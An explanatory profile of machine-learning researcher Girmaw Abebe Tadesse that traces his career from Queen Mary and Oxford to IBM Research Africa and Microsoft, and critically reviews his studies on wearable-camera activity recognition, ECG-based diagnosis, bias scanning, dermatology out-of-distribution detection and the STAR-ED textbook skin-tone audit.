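# Girmaw Abebe Tadesse: education, career and research

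## Education and career

Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a researcher in machine learning, in which programs learn rules from examples. He works from Nairobi, managing the Africa team of Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, which builds AI systems for problems in agriculture, health care and biodiversity. He was previously a staff research scientist at IBM Research Africa and, before that, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oxford. His doctorate is from Queen Mary University of London. Over about ten years of publishing, his research has moved from video shot with body-worn cameras to medical recordings, then to faults in datasets and models, and lately to satellite imagery.

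Microsoft lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as Principal Research Science Manager on his undated profile page, and no report of a later move had appeared by early December 2026. The page also lists his previous posts in order but without dates, so the chronology has to come from his thesis, the affiliations on his papers and a few public notices, which leave gaps.

### Degrees

On the title page of his 2018 thesis, *Human activity recognition using a wearable camera*, Tadesse lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, with distinction, from 2007 and a master's in telecommunications engineering from 2012. He does not name a university for either, and his later biographies start with the doctorate, so it is unclear where he earned these two degrees or what he did between them.

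Tadesse submitted his thesis to Queen Mary's School of Electronic Engineering and Computer Science in March 2018, and the university keeps it in its repository. He mentions four years in the acknowledgements, which would put the start around 2014. Andrea Cavallaro was his first supervisor and Andreu Català his second. He also thanks Xavier Parra, a co-author on one of the journal papers behind the thesis, and Miles Hansard, his independent assessor. The research was about recognising what people are doing from video recorded by cameras they wear.

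The doctorate was part of Erasmus Mundus, a European Union programme that funds degrees run jointly by universities in several countries. In a joint doctorate, the candidate completes one research project, normally spends time at more than one partner university, and receives either a joint degree or separate degrees from two or more of them. Tadesse's programme, Interactive and Cognitive Environments, was run by Queen Mary, the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, the University of Genoa in Italy and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona. Under the programme's rules, Genoa also awarded him the Italian doctoral title. His biographies therefore mention a "double doctorate", meaning two titles for a single thesis.

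Microsoft also says he interned or worked at UPC, KU Leuven in Belgium and INESC-ID, a research institute in Portugal, but gives no dates. Of the three, only UPC was one of the five partners, so his time there may well have been part of the doctorate.

He publishes as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse and as Girmaw Abebe, and a search for only one name will miss much of his work. Four of the five papers he lists at the front of his thesis are under the shorter name. CSAuthors, an index of computer-science publications, lists him as *Girmaw Abebe*, with at least 55 items from 2016 to 2025. That total includes the thesis, a dataset and a published correction, so the number of separate studies is somewhat lower.

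### Oxford, IBM and Microsoft

Tadesse held a postdoctoral post at Oxford, a research position for someone who already has a doctorate. He worked with clinicians and hospitals in China and Vietnam on software to help diagnose disease. His profiles don't give a start date, but he probably arrived between his thesis and the end of 2019. The clearest evidence is *Severity Detection Tool for Patients with Infectious Disease*, a December 2019 paper on patients in Vietnam that lists his Oxford engineering address for correspondence. His first medical paper in the CSAuthors index is also from 2019, and the earlier papers listed there are all about wearable cameras.

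By 2020 he was at IBM Research Africa. The evidence is *IBM Awards for Girmaw*, a February 2021 notice in which his previous employer, the University of Oxford, congratulated him on two IBM prizes. He won the "first plateau" prize for filing his first four patents, and another for the most publications at IBM Africa for 2020. His papers from that year cover a mixture of subjects, as often happens around a change of job, because journals can take many months to publish a paper. Several deal with heart recordings and infectious disease, which were his subjects at Oxford. Another predicts newborn deaths in sub-Saharan Africa from linked surveys, which is much closer to his later work at IBM.

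He was a Staff Research Scientist there. Microsoft describes the work as finding and characterising systematic deviations in data and machine-learning models, and credits him with leading several projects in "trustworthy AI". Oxford was an outside collaborator in this period, as were Stanford, Harvard and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation.

Tadesse's move to Microsoft is harder to date, but he probably left IBM in 2023 or not long before. *Weak Labeling for Cropland Mapping in Africa* (Hacheme, Zaytar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from January 2024, lists his affiliation as Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, so he had moved by then. The US patent office was still publishing IBM applications with his name on them in early January 2025. It normally publishes an application about 18 months after the first filing, so these were probably filed around the middle of 2023. This does not prove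 that he was still at IBM that summer, because a company can file after an inventor has left.

The record is clearer from 2024 on. The organisers of the Applied Machine Learning Days conference in Africa introduced him as a Microsoft manager on their speaker page, AMLD's *Girmaw Abebe Tadesse*. The Kenya Space Agency did the same in *Dr. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse* (2024) and added that he leads the lab's Africa team. It listed itself among his partners, along with the health charity Amref Health Africa, the satellite company Planet and the agricultural research network CGIAR. In April 2025 the AI for Good team and Microsoft Research Africa, a separate group within the company, held a seminar in Nairobi, and Microsoft's *AI for Africa's Future* (2025) lists him under the Microsoft affiliation.

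### Patents, awards and professional service

The Kenya Space Agency credits Tadesse with over 20 patents. Centring Data in African AI's *Speakers*, a page of workshop biographies, gives the figure as over 20 *US* patents, about twice as many as the public lists of granted patents support.

The difference probably comes from whether applications are counted along with granted patents. An application becomes a patent only if an examiner accepts that the invention is new and not obvious. Patent Leaderboard's *Girmaw Abebe Tadesse*, a tally of granted US patents, lists ten for him, dated January 2023 to August 2025, all under IBM. Trea's *Girmaw Abebe Tadesse*, another patent index, lists nine of these ten grants and 18 published applications. Nine of those applications later became patents. Merging the two lists without duplicates gives 19 inventions, ten with patents and nine with no grant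 in either list. "Over 20" therefore looks like a count of filings, perhaps including some that Trea does not cover. It is too high for a count of granted US patents, unless both lists have missed many.

Five of the ten patents concern speech and video. The pandemic seems to have prompted some of these, such as those on correcting the sound of a voice behind a face covering, interpreting interruptions in conference calls and making a recorded presentation look live. Others are closer to his papers, including those on predicting infection risk, linking records across datasets and analysing subgroups in A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of something). All ten have co-inventors, including Komminist Weldemariam on eight and Celia Cintas on five.

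His other honours are harder to check. The workshop biography mentions best paper awards at conferences without naming a paper or a conference. It and the Kenya Space Agency both list *Nature* among the journals that have published him. The CSAuthors index has papers of his in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and *npj Digital Medicine*, which come from the same publisher, but none in *Nature*. A computer science index could miss a *Nature* paper, but more likely the biographies are using the name to refer to the publisher's related journals.

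Microsoft and AMLD both describe him as an executive member of the Kenya Section of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. He may no longer be one. IEEE (2025) invited members to question the candidates for a new Kenya committee, to serve in 2026 and 2027, and it is unclear whether he stood.

He also reviews papers for journals and sits on programme committees, which choose the papers a conference accepts. His biographies name four conferences where he was a committee member or speaker, without separating the two roles: ICLR in Kigali (2023) and Vienna (2024), IJCAI in Jeju (2024), and ICCV in Paris, which they date to 2024. That date must be a mistake, because ICCV met in Paris in 2023 and did not meet in 2024. He probably had a larger role in Machine Learning for Health, a 2021 symposium, because he is an author of both its proceedings and its collection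 of abstracts, which organisers usually compile.

### Scoring a classifier

Much of Tadesse's research builds or tests classifiers, models that assign each input, such as an image or a patient record, to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers fit a classifier to a training set of examples with known answers, then score it on a test set they have kept back. A model can score very well on its training examples by memorizing details peculiar to them, so only the test score indicates how well it classifies new inputs.

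The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it is misleading when one category is rare. Suppose 105 of 1,000 images show dark skin and the task is to find them. A model that always answers "light" finds none of the 105, but it is still 89.5% accurate because it is right about the other 895.

Two other measures bring this out. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really belong to the category, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

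F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model must do well on both to get a good F1 score. Of three imaginary models tested on the same 1,000 images, the last finds 95 of the 105 dark-skin images and wrongly flags 120 of the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "light" | 89.5% | undefined | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
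| Always answers "dark" | 10.5% | 0.105 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Finds 95, with 120 false alarms | 87.0% | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The useless model in the top row has the highest accuracy. The last model has by far the highest F1 score, although more than half of its flags are wrong.

An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a model makes; that requires separate figures for precision and recall. Hacheme and colleagues trained a model to find cropland using only 33 human-annotated labels, and its F1 score for cropland rose from 0.53 to 0.84 when they added automatically mined examples of land that is not cropland. A score of 0.53 could mean that precision and recall were both about one half, or that the model found nearly every field but was wrong in almost two thirds of the places it marked.

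Most classifiers give each input a number, and someone must then choose the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all depend on that cut-off, but the AUC (also called AUROC) does not. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the skin example, there are 105 × 895, or 93,975, pairs of one dark-skin and one light-skin image, and an AUC of 0.9 means the model ranks the dark-skin image higher in about 84,600 of them.

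A test with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms if the condition is rare. For example, suppose a test catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients of whom ten are ill, it detects nine of the ill and flags 99 healthy people.

The source of the test data matters at least as much as the choice of score. If the training and test sets both come from one hospital, they share its equipment, patient mix and staff habits, and a model that relies on any of these will score well there but may fail elsewhere. An external test, which uses data from a different source than the model was built on, can expose this. It takes more work because someone has to find a second hospital, camera or region and label its data in the same way, and many machine learning studies don't include one.

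## Tests on recorded signals: wearable cameras and medical diagnosis

A camera worn on the chest shows nothing of its wearer except an occasional hand, so a program has to use the motion of the whole picture to tell whether the wearer is walking, running or sitting. Tadesse tried three methods for doing this in his 2018 thesis, which was on this problem. He later used parts of them at Oxford on heart and pulse recordings.

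The picture also moves for reasons unrelated to the activity. Passers-by cross it, the wearer's hands block it and fast motion blurs it. If the camera is head-mounted, the picture also moves when the wearer looks around while sitting still.

### Measuring motion in the video

The first method begins with optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture shifts between frames. Tadesse assumed that the wearer's body movement causes most of this shift, so he sampled it on a coarse grid of 20 × 20 points. For each clip of about three seconds, he counted the shifts by size and by direction. He also used the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into slow and fast oscillations, to measure how quickly the motion alternated.

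Telling these activities apart requires measuring both the direction and the amount of motion. Sitting down and standing up produce similar amounts of motion in opposite directions, while walking and sprinting differ mainly in amount. The average shift was more than one pixel in 87% of sprinting frames but only 45% of walking frames.

He also wanted the kind of data that an accelerometer, the motion sensor in a phone, would give, but without having to synchronise a second device with the camera. His substitute was the centre of brightness, which works like a centre of mass with brightness in place of weight. If I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y), the centre is at

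x̄ = Σ x·I(x, y) ÷ Σ I(x, y) and ȳ = Σ y·I(x, y) ÷ Σ I(x, y),

where the sums run over all the pixels in the frame. The change in this position from one frame to the next is a "virtual" velocity, and the change in the velocity is a virtual acceleration. From these he computed the usual accelerometer statistics, such as the mean, the spread and the strength of the slow oscillations. The centre can also jump when a bright object enters at the edge of the picture, so he smoothed the signal first.

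Tadesse filmed two datasets for these tests, one indoors and one on a basketball court, and made both public. He also used two datasets from other researchers, one filmed from a toy robot that people hug, wave at or punch, and the other from the backs of dogs.

| Dataset | Who took part | Activities | How he split the clips | F1, his features | F1, best older features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 1 person | 8 | At random, 80% for training | 0.88 | 0.88 |
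| Basketball | 4 people | 11 | One player held out at a time | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Toy robot | 8 people | 7 | At random, half for training | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Dogs | 4 dogs | 10 | At random, half for training | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Much of this came from the virtual motion signals. Adding them raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.80 on the basketball clips and from 0.51 to 0.61 on the dog clips, but made no difference on the indoor clips.

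The basketball result is better evidence than the indoor one, even though the score is lower. All the indoor clips come from one person, and the random split put similar clips in both the training and the test set. In the basketball test, the classifier had to recognise the movements of a player it had not been trained on. But its performance varied widely by activity, with an F1 of 0.98 for shooting and only 0.38 for jogging and 0.41 for running, two activities it often confused.

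Tadesse also trained the classifier on the basketball footage and tested it on footage from one person moving through busy streets around sunset. Its F1 score fell to 0.56, compared with 0.51 for the best of the older methods.

### Using the order of activities

The second method uses earlier clips to help classify the current one, because three seconds of video can be ambiguous and people rarely change activity that quickly. Its first layer answers five either-or questions about each clip, such as whether the wearer is staying put or moving about, and whether a moving wearer is running or walking. Its second layer combines these answers with a weighted average of the answers for the previous 13 clips, or about 20 seconds. The weight of a clip d steps back is proportional to exp(−d/13), so the most recent of the 13 counts about two and a half times as much as the oldest.

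A final step smooths doubtful decisions. If the top activity scores more than six times as high as the second, the program keeps its decision. Otherwise, it takes its recent decisions into account and checks again.

Tadesse tested this on nearly 15 hours of video from HUJI, a public collection filmed with head-mounted cameras. Averaged over six activities, precision was 78% and recall 79%, compared with 69% and 71% for the features from his first method. He attributed most of the gain to the use of earlier clips. Using earlier clips with older methods also raised their average recognition rate by 17 to 26 percentage points.

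The model did far worse on standing than its averages suggest. It found only 3% of the standing clips, down from 15% with the earlier features, but 99% of the running clips. People in these videos mostly stand for short spells between other activities, so the smoothing tended to label standing as the previous activity. Standing also made up only 5% of the footage, compared with 47% for running. Cutting every activity down to the same amount of training data raised recall for standing to 40% but lowered it for most of the others.

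### Turning movement into pictures

For the third method, Tadesse replaced hand-designed features with a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns to recognise visual patterns. He had far too little data to train one from scratch, so he used transfer learning, which reuses a model trained on one task as the starting point for another. He started with Inception-v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

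A spectrogram turns a motion signal, which is a list of numbers over time, into an image that an image network can process. A program cuts the signal into short overlapping pieces, applies the Fourier transform to each and lays the results side by side. Time runs along one axis and frequency along the other, and the brightness of each point shows the strength of that frequency at that moment. A steady walk would appear as a band at the frequency of the steps.

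Tadesse made three spectrograms for each clip, showing horizontal motion, vertical motion and the direction of motion. He stacked them as the red, green and blue channels of a colour image, saved it as a JPEG, and used Inception-v3 to reduce it to 2,048 numbers. He did this for both the optical flow and the centre of brightness, then passed the results to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent model that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward.

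He tested this on the same HUJI footage, but merged sitting and standing into one category, which removed the hardest distinction. Before he added the LSTM, F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the best competing method. Adding the LSTM raised average recall from about 74% to 79%. The method still identified only 59% of stair-climbing clips, probably because it discards the scene's appearance, which makes stairs easier to recognize than motion does.

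The same conversion works for real motion sensors, whose three axes fill the three colour channels. Tadesse used two public collections of phone recordings, ActiveMiles, with ten people, and WISDM, with more than 500. In tenfold tests, which divide the data into ten parts and test on each in turn, accuracy was 98.8% on ActiveMiles and 97.3% on WISDM. An image network with no training on motion data could evidently tell the activities apart, but a good set of hand-designed features did about as well, at 98.1% and 97.6%.

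His other test on the same data also makes these figures look much less reliable. When he used one fixed half of ActiveMiles for training and the other for testing, average recall was 55%, whereas his tenfold results work out at about 91%. The two tests used different classifiers and amounts of training data, so the way the data was split can't explain the whole gap. But it may explain much of the gap if the tenfold test put recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets.

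Finally, he combined camera and accelerometer data, using recordings from basketball players who had worn both. The combination reached 83% precision and 76% recall. Hand-designed features from the accelerometer alone reached 76% precision and the same recall, so the camera added fairly little.

### Heart recordings from Guangdong

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity over time, so it can be processed in the same way as the body-motion signals in Tadesse's thesis. Tadesse, Zhu and colleagues did this at Oxford in *Cardiovascular disease diagnosis using cross-domain transfer learning* (2019). According to the summary in *Transfer learning in ECG diagnosis* (2025), they converted ECGs into spectrograms and applied Inception-v3 with the weights it had learned from photographs.

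A larger study followed with the Guangdong Cardiovascular Institute in China. In *DeepMI*, Tadesse, Javed and colleagues (2021) used ECGs from 17,381 patients, of whom 11,853 had had a heart attack. They wanted to detect heart attacks and classify each one by age as acute (within seven days), recent (up to 30 days) or old. Surgeons need to know how recent an attack was because operating soon after one is riskier, and in an emergency the patient's history may not be available.

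Each ECG lasted ten seconds and had 12 leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles. The researchers cut every lead into 19 overlapping one-second windows, made a spectrogram of each window and ran it through the image network, with an LSTM to model the sequence of windows. They tried three ways of combining the leads: tiling the 12 spectrograms into one picture, joining the features extracted from each lead, and pooling the decisions of 12 separate models. Joining the features worked best. Tiling, the simplest method, worked worst, probably because it blurs the differences between leads before the model can use them.

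The main version had an AUC of 0.967 for identifying normal ECGs, but only 0.829 for acute heart attacks, 0.738 for old ones and 0.686 for recent ones. The ECG therefore showed fairly reliably whether a patient had had a heart attack, but indicated rather poorly when it had happened. MnasNet, a smaller network designed for mobile devices, had a slightly higher average AUC (0.818 against 0.805), which is useful for hospitals without powerful computers.

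In a separate two-way test using MnasNet and tiled spectrograms, the model missed almost a third of the heart attacks despite a high AUC of 0.852.

The results also call for caution because cardiologists dated the attacks using both hospital records and the ECGs, so the reference dates were not fully independent of the signal being tested. In addition, all these patients came from one institute. Tadesse and colleagues also tested their approach on a public dataset of 148 heart attack patients and 52 healthy people, where it beat both hand-designed features and networks trained from scratch. But they appear to have trained a new model on that dataset, which would make this a second internal test rather than an external one.

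### Tetanus and hand, foot and mouth disease in Vietnam

The Vietnamese study, *Severity Detection Tool for Patients with Infectious Disease*, dealt with failure of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and blood pressure. This failure is the main cause of death in both tetanus and hand, foot and mouth disease, and it is hard to detect early. Tadesse and his co-authors used an older approach, without spectrogram images or neural networks. They computed simple statistics and Fourier features from ECG and pulse recordings, much as Tadesse had for the virtual motion signals, and cited his 2016 wearable-camera paper for some of these features.

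The recordings came from 74 patients with hand, foot and mouth disease, most of them under three years old, and ten adults with tetanus in intensive care. The children wore a small ECG patch for 24 hours at a time. Sorting them into three grades of severity gave an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.36 for standard heart rate variability analysis. Separating moderate from severe tetanus gave an F1 of 0.86 with five-minute stretches of ECG and 0.93 with one-minute stretches.

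The tetanus scores are weaker evidence than they look. The ten patients supplied 3,077 five-minute stretches of ECG, and the researchers put 80% of the data in the training set and 20% in the test set. They do not say whether they kept each patient's recordings in the same set. If they didn't, the classifier could have learned to recognise each patient's ECG and given it the grade it had seen for that patient in training. Tadesse had discussed this problem in his thesis and recommended testing on people whose data was not used in training. The reported margins of error, mostly below one percentage point, come from restarting the classifier 100 times, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary with other patients.

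The authors called the work a "proof-of-principle", and the term also fits the Guangdong study. Both studies showed that body signals carry information about a diagnosis, but neither tested its tool on new patients as they arrived. That matters particularly for hand, foot and mouth disease, where hospitals admit many mild cases because doctors can't tell which children will deteriorate. The tool was trained to reproduce a grade that doctors had already given, not to predict who would get worse. To show a benefit, a trial would have to find that doctors using the tool could safely send more children home or treat the dangerous cases sooner.

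The methods are now dated. Researchers have moved on to foundation models, which learn from very large collections of recordings and then need fewer labelled examples for each new task (*A deep foundation model for electrocardiogram interpretation*, 2025). One such model for heart signals used data from 1.7 million patients, about a hundred times as many as DeepMI, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford led cardiac AI research featured in Nature Machine Intelligence*.

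## Audits of data, models and medical textbooks

At IBM Research Africa, Tadesse worked mostly on finding faults in existing data and models. He looked, for example, for groups of people a model treats unusually, images unlike anything in a model's training data, and textbooks with very few pictures of dark skin.

Celia Cintas and Skyler Speakman, both at IBM in Nairobi, co-wrote many of these papers with him. Kush Varshney of IBM in New York State joined the dermatology projects, and James Zou and Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford University worked on the textbook audit.

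### Scanning for unusual groups

The usual check for unfairness compares a model's decisions across one attribute picked in advance, such as race or age. It can miss a group defined by two attributes together. An illustration in *humancompatible.detect Toolkit for Bias Detection* (2025) shows a classifier that accepts equal shares of every age group and every race but rejects all "young blue people". Here is how that could happen with 300 imaginary loan applicants:

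| Accepted | Blue | Green | Both colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Older | 40 of 80 | 40 of 120 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both ages | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |

A check by age finds nothing, and neither does a check by colour.

Subset scanning searches for the group of records, or of a network's internal activations, that departs most from what is expected. Tadesse and his co-authors used it on records in *Systematic Discovery of Bias in Data* (2022) and *Detecting Systematic Deviations in Data and Models* (2023). The scan needs an expected value for each record. This can be the average rate of some outcome across the dataset in a data audit, and it is the probability the model gave for that record in a model audit.

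The next step is to score groups. For models, the 2023 paper uses a "bias score" from Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*. For a group S, it is

F(S) = the maximum over q of [ ln(q) × Σ yᵢ − Σ ln(1 − pᵢ + q·pᵢ) ],

where the sums run over the records in the group, pᵢ is the expected probability of the outcome, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The number q is the factor by which the group's odds differ from the expected odds. If the expectations are right, q is close to 1 and the score is close to 0.

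The formula becomes simpler when every record has the same expected rate e. For a group of n records with an observed rate r, it reduces to the Berk-Jones statistic:

F = n × [ r·ln(r/e) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − e)) ].

Suppose 5% of records are expected to be surprising, but a group of 100 contains 20 of them. Its score is 100 × [0.20 × ln(4) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.95)], or about 14.0. A group of 20 with four surprising records has the same 20% rate but scores about 2.8, because such a rate is more likely to arise by chance in a small group. In the loan table, every group defined by age alone or colour alone scores exactly 0, while the group of 20 young blue applicants scores about 10.2.

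Scoring every possible group is infeasible unless the table is small. With ten attributes of five values each, there are 31 ways to choose one or more values of each attribute, which gives about 820 trillion groups. Neill had shown in 2012 that many scores allow a shortcut. When expected rates are equal, the program can rank an attribute's five values by their observed rates, then test only the top value, the top two, and so on, which takes five tests instead of 31. It does this for one attribute while holding the others fixed, moves to the next, and repeats until the score stops rising. This search can stop at a group that scores well but not highest, so the program repeats it from several random starting points.

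A search this wide will always find some group that stands out, so Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes assuming the model is right, scan those, and see how often chance alone gives as high a score. They can also penalise groups with complicated descriptions.

*Beyond Protected Attributes* (Oshingbesan, Omondi and colleagues, 2022), which Tadesse co-wrote, compared several such methods on three socially relevant datasets. It argued for looking beyond predefined groups, but also for balancing exploration with confirmation. That balance matters because a group found by a scan is a hypothesis. Its high score could come from discrimination, a recording error, a real difference between people or a poor choice of expected value, and the scan cannot distinguish between these causes.

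The group also applied the method to problems other than fairness, in papers on detecting attacks on networks that estimate motion in video and on characterising the "creativity" of generative models (ML Anthology, *Tadesse, Girmaw Abebe*).

### Recognising unfamiliar skin images

An out-of-distribution input differs from the data a model was trained on, so the model's output may be unreliable. A classifier trained to recognize seven skin diseases will assign one of the seven to a patient with an eighth, sometimes with high confidence. A detector that screens images before they reach the classifier could send such cases to a doctor instead.

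In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) built an out-of-distribution detector by scanning the inside of a skin disease classifier. They first recorded how strongly each node, or artificial neuron, responded to familiar images. For a new image, they then gave each node a p-value, roughly the share of familiar images that produced at least as strong a response. A low p-value means an unusually strong response.

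The scan searches for the set of nodes whose p-values are jointly most surprising. For example, if five nodes have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40 and 0.90, the Berk-Jones formula gives the lowest one alone a score of 4.6, the lowest two 7.8 and the lowest three 10.5. Adding the fourth cuts the score to 3.7, so the first three are the most anomalous set.

Kim and colleagues trained the classifier on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They tested the detector on images from different equipment, mostly phones and ordinary digital cameras, and on images of two diseases they had kept out of training, dermatofibroma (a harmless skin nodule) and vascular lesions. The simplest competing method, the softmax score, uses only the classifier's confidence in its top answer. ODIN is a refinement of that method.

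| Method | AUC, different equipment | AUC, dermatofibroma | AUC, vascular lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.744 | 0.809 | 0.732 |
| ODIN | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.653 |
| Scan of the final layer | 0.682 | 0.808 | 0.708 |
| Scan of all eight layers, with altered images | 0.910 | 0.476 | 0.404 |

The last version slightly alters every image before scanning it, and that step accounts for most of its success with images from different equipment. On unknown diseases, this version did worse than guessing. The researchers think the alteration blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another. This is a serious practical limit, because a clinic doesn't know in advance which kind of unfamiliar image it will get. The researchers set the strength of the alteration at a level where the softmax score fell to the level of guessing on both problems, so they may have used the test images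 to choose it.

Kim and colleagues then split the unfamiliar images by skin tone. In 13 of 18 comparisons, the detectors did better on dark skin than on lighter skin. They suspected that the classifier's training data included so little dark skin that it treated the skin itself as unfamiliar. Such a detector might also flag images of dark-skinned patients whose disease the classifier was trained to recognize. They did not test for this, since they split only the unfamiliar images by tone. The disease results also rest on very few dark-skin images, with ten of dermatofibroma and nine of vascular lesions.

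Tadesse later returned to the problem in a 2024 conference paper, listed in the CSAuthors index *Girmaw Abebe*, on how the mix of skin tones in dermatology data affects such detectors. Kim and colleagues had suggested that it might.

### STAR-ED: from PDF to skin tone

Doctors also learn from examples, many of them in textbooks. Researchers had counted the skin tones in these books by hand. Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2023) automated the count in *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning*. They used the Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale of skin tone from I to VI. Types V and VI are brown and black skin.

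STAR-ED first runs a PDF through an IBM document reader that finds each picture and its position on the page. A classifier then separates pictures of skin from other images, such as diagrams and microscope slides. It uses only 38 numbers per image, 32 describing the directions of edges and six describing colour and brightness. Next, the program masks the parts of each picture that do not look like skin, such as clothes and background. Finally, a neural network sorts the remaining pixels into two groups, types I–IV and types V–VI.

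The researchers trained the skin detector on DermEducation, a private set of 2,708 images for dermatologists studying for board exams. For skin tone, they retrained a network already trained on ImageNet, using 16,012 images from Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of clinical photographs. Of those images, 2,168 showed skin types V–VI.

They tested the system on four dermatology textbooks. The team trained people without dermatology degrees to label the pictures, and these labels agreed with experts' labels at rates of about 0.86 to 0.89 on a subset from three of the books.

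| Textbook | Images labelled by tone | Types V–VI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rook's Textbook of Dermatology* | 340 | 21 | 6.2% |
| *Dermatology* (Bolognia and co-editors) | 3,164 | 311 | 9.8% |
| *Fitzpatrick's Color Atlas* | 820 | 73 | 8.9% |
| *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology* | 1,841 | 221 | 12.0% |
| All four | 6,165 | 626 | 10.2% |

Tadesse and colleagues report that types V–VI make up 10.5% of all skin images, close to the 10.2% in these counts. They also describe 10.5% as the highest share in any of the books, which conflicts with the 12% for *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology*. The discrepancy is small and doesn't change the result.

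The detector found skin images with an AUC of 0.96 and an F1 score of 0.90, averaged over the four textbooks. This was an external test, since the detector was trained on DermEducation. The skin-tone scores, an AUC of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.91, are averages from fivefold cross-validation within Fitzpatrick17k, although the paper's abstract gives them alongside the textbook results. The network got the same two scores on DermEducation, which was not used to train it, so they have external support too. The tone scores for the individual textbooks appear only in a chart.

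The F1 of 0.91 is also less impressive than it looks, because it is an average of the two groups' F1 scores weighted by group size, and the group of lighter images is far larger. On Fitzpatrick17k, labelling every image "I–IV" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.80 without identifying any images of dark skin. The AUC of 0.87 is a better guide.

The masking is the weakest step. The team compared the masks with a dermatologist's outlines on only 22 images, and the average overlap (the area both marked as skin, divided by the area either marked) was 0.51. The program wrongly kept about 24% of all pixels and wrongly dropped about 5%. It kept too much partly because it included diseased skin, which the dermatologist left out. A dark or inflamed patch can therefore affect the estimate of a person's normal skin tone, as can lighting and camera settings.

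In an audit, an accurate total matters more than a correct label for each picture, but labeling errors don't always cancel out. A classifier that is right 90% of the time for both light and dark skin would report 18% dark skin in a book where the true share is 10%, because it would mislabel a tenth of the many lighter images. Tadesse and colleagues say their estimates came close to the hand counts in the four textbooks. A publisher using the tool on a very different book should check a sample by hand.

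STAR-ED saves time by producing its assessment in minutes, whereas labelling the textbook images by hand took more than 100 person-hours. An earlier version had slightly higher scores, with AUCs of 0.98 for finding skin images and 0.89 for skin tone, according to slides by Tadesse (2021), *Representation Analysis in Academic Materials*. The later figures are preferable because they come from a fuller set of tests.

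Dividing skin tones into two groups is coarse, since types I to IV run from very pale to light brown. A book with only pale skin could get the same result as one with a good range of medium tones. Cintas (2025), in *Towards fairness in machine learning for dermatology*, concedes that the method loses detail but defends the split because it captures the tones that books have most often left out. The split is reasonable for a first check but less useful to an editor deciding which pictures to add.

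### What the missing pictures mean for patients

Later evidence suggests the problem extends beyond dermatology textbooks and English-language books. In *Representation of different skin colors in German nursing textbooks*, Nagata, Ohde and Kottner (2026) used the ten-step Monk scale to examine 475 images in ten current books. They classed 440 as light, 35 as medium and none as dark. Of the 48 signs and diseases shown, 34 appeared only on light skin.

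That last figure may matter more to a student than STAR-ED's overall share of dark-skin images. A book could have plenty of these images and still show a common rash or an early pressure sore only on white skin, where redness is easier to see.

The right share is also unclear. Matching a country's population, matching its patients and showing each skin tone equally often would all give different targets. An audit can report that 10% of pictures show brown or black skin, but whether that is too few depends on the target chosen, just as subset scanning depends on an expected value. The choice hardly matters for the German books, because zero is too low by any of these standards.

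The effect on patients is harder to establish because neither audit followed any students or patients. Tadesse and colleagues note that patients of colour are diagnosed with skin cancer later and write that unbalanced teaching materials "could contribute" to such disparities. This is plausible because skin cancer can look different on dark skin. Cintas gives the example of basal cell carcinoma, a common type that looks pink and pearly on light skin but may be pigmented and shiny on dark skin. But late diagnosis can have other causes, such as poor access to a specialist. A direct test would teach comparable groups of students from different sets of pictures and then compare their diagnoses on dark skin.

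### Working on data rather than models

Tadesse's fullest statement about data is *Advances, challenges and opportunities in creating data for trustworthy AI* (2022), which he wrote with Liang, Zou and four other colleagues. They argue that creating the right data is increasingly the biggest challenge in putting AI to use. Automated tools can already build very good models for many tasks, but designing, cleaning and labelling the data often still takes custom manual work. They therefore want researchers to make each stage of creating data more systematic, from deciding what to collect to evaluating the finished dataset.

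It isn't possible to say which parts of that argument are his, but he clearly agreed with its general direction. Tadesse ended his 2021 slides on the textbook audit with "Data-centric - the way forward!" He also co-wrote a 2024 paper with 37 others on the past, present and future of data-centric machine learning.

Research on skin images supports the emphasis on data, but does not show that a shortage of dark-skin images explains every failure. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019), an early IBM study by Kinyanjui, Odonga, Cintas, Varshney and others, found too few images of dark skin in two public datasets, but no trend in the model's accuracy by skin tone. The researchers did not take this as proof of fairness, and called for tests on datasets with more dark skin.

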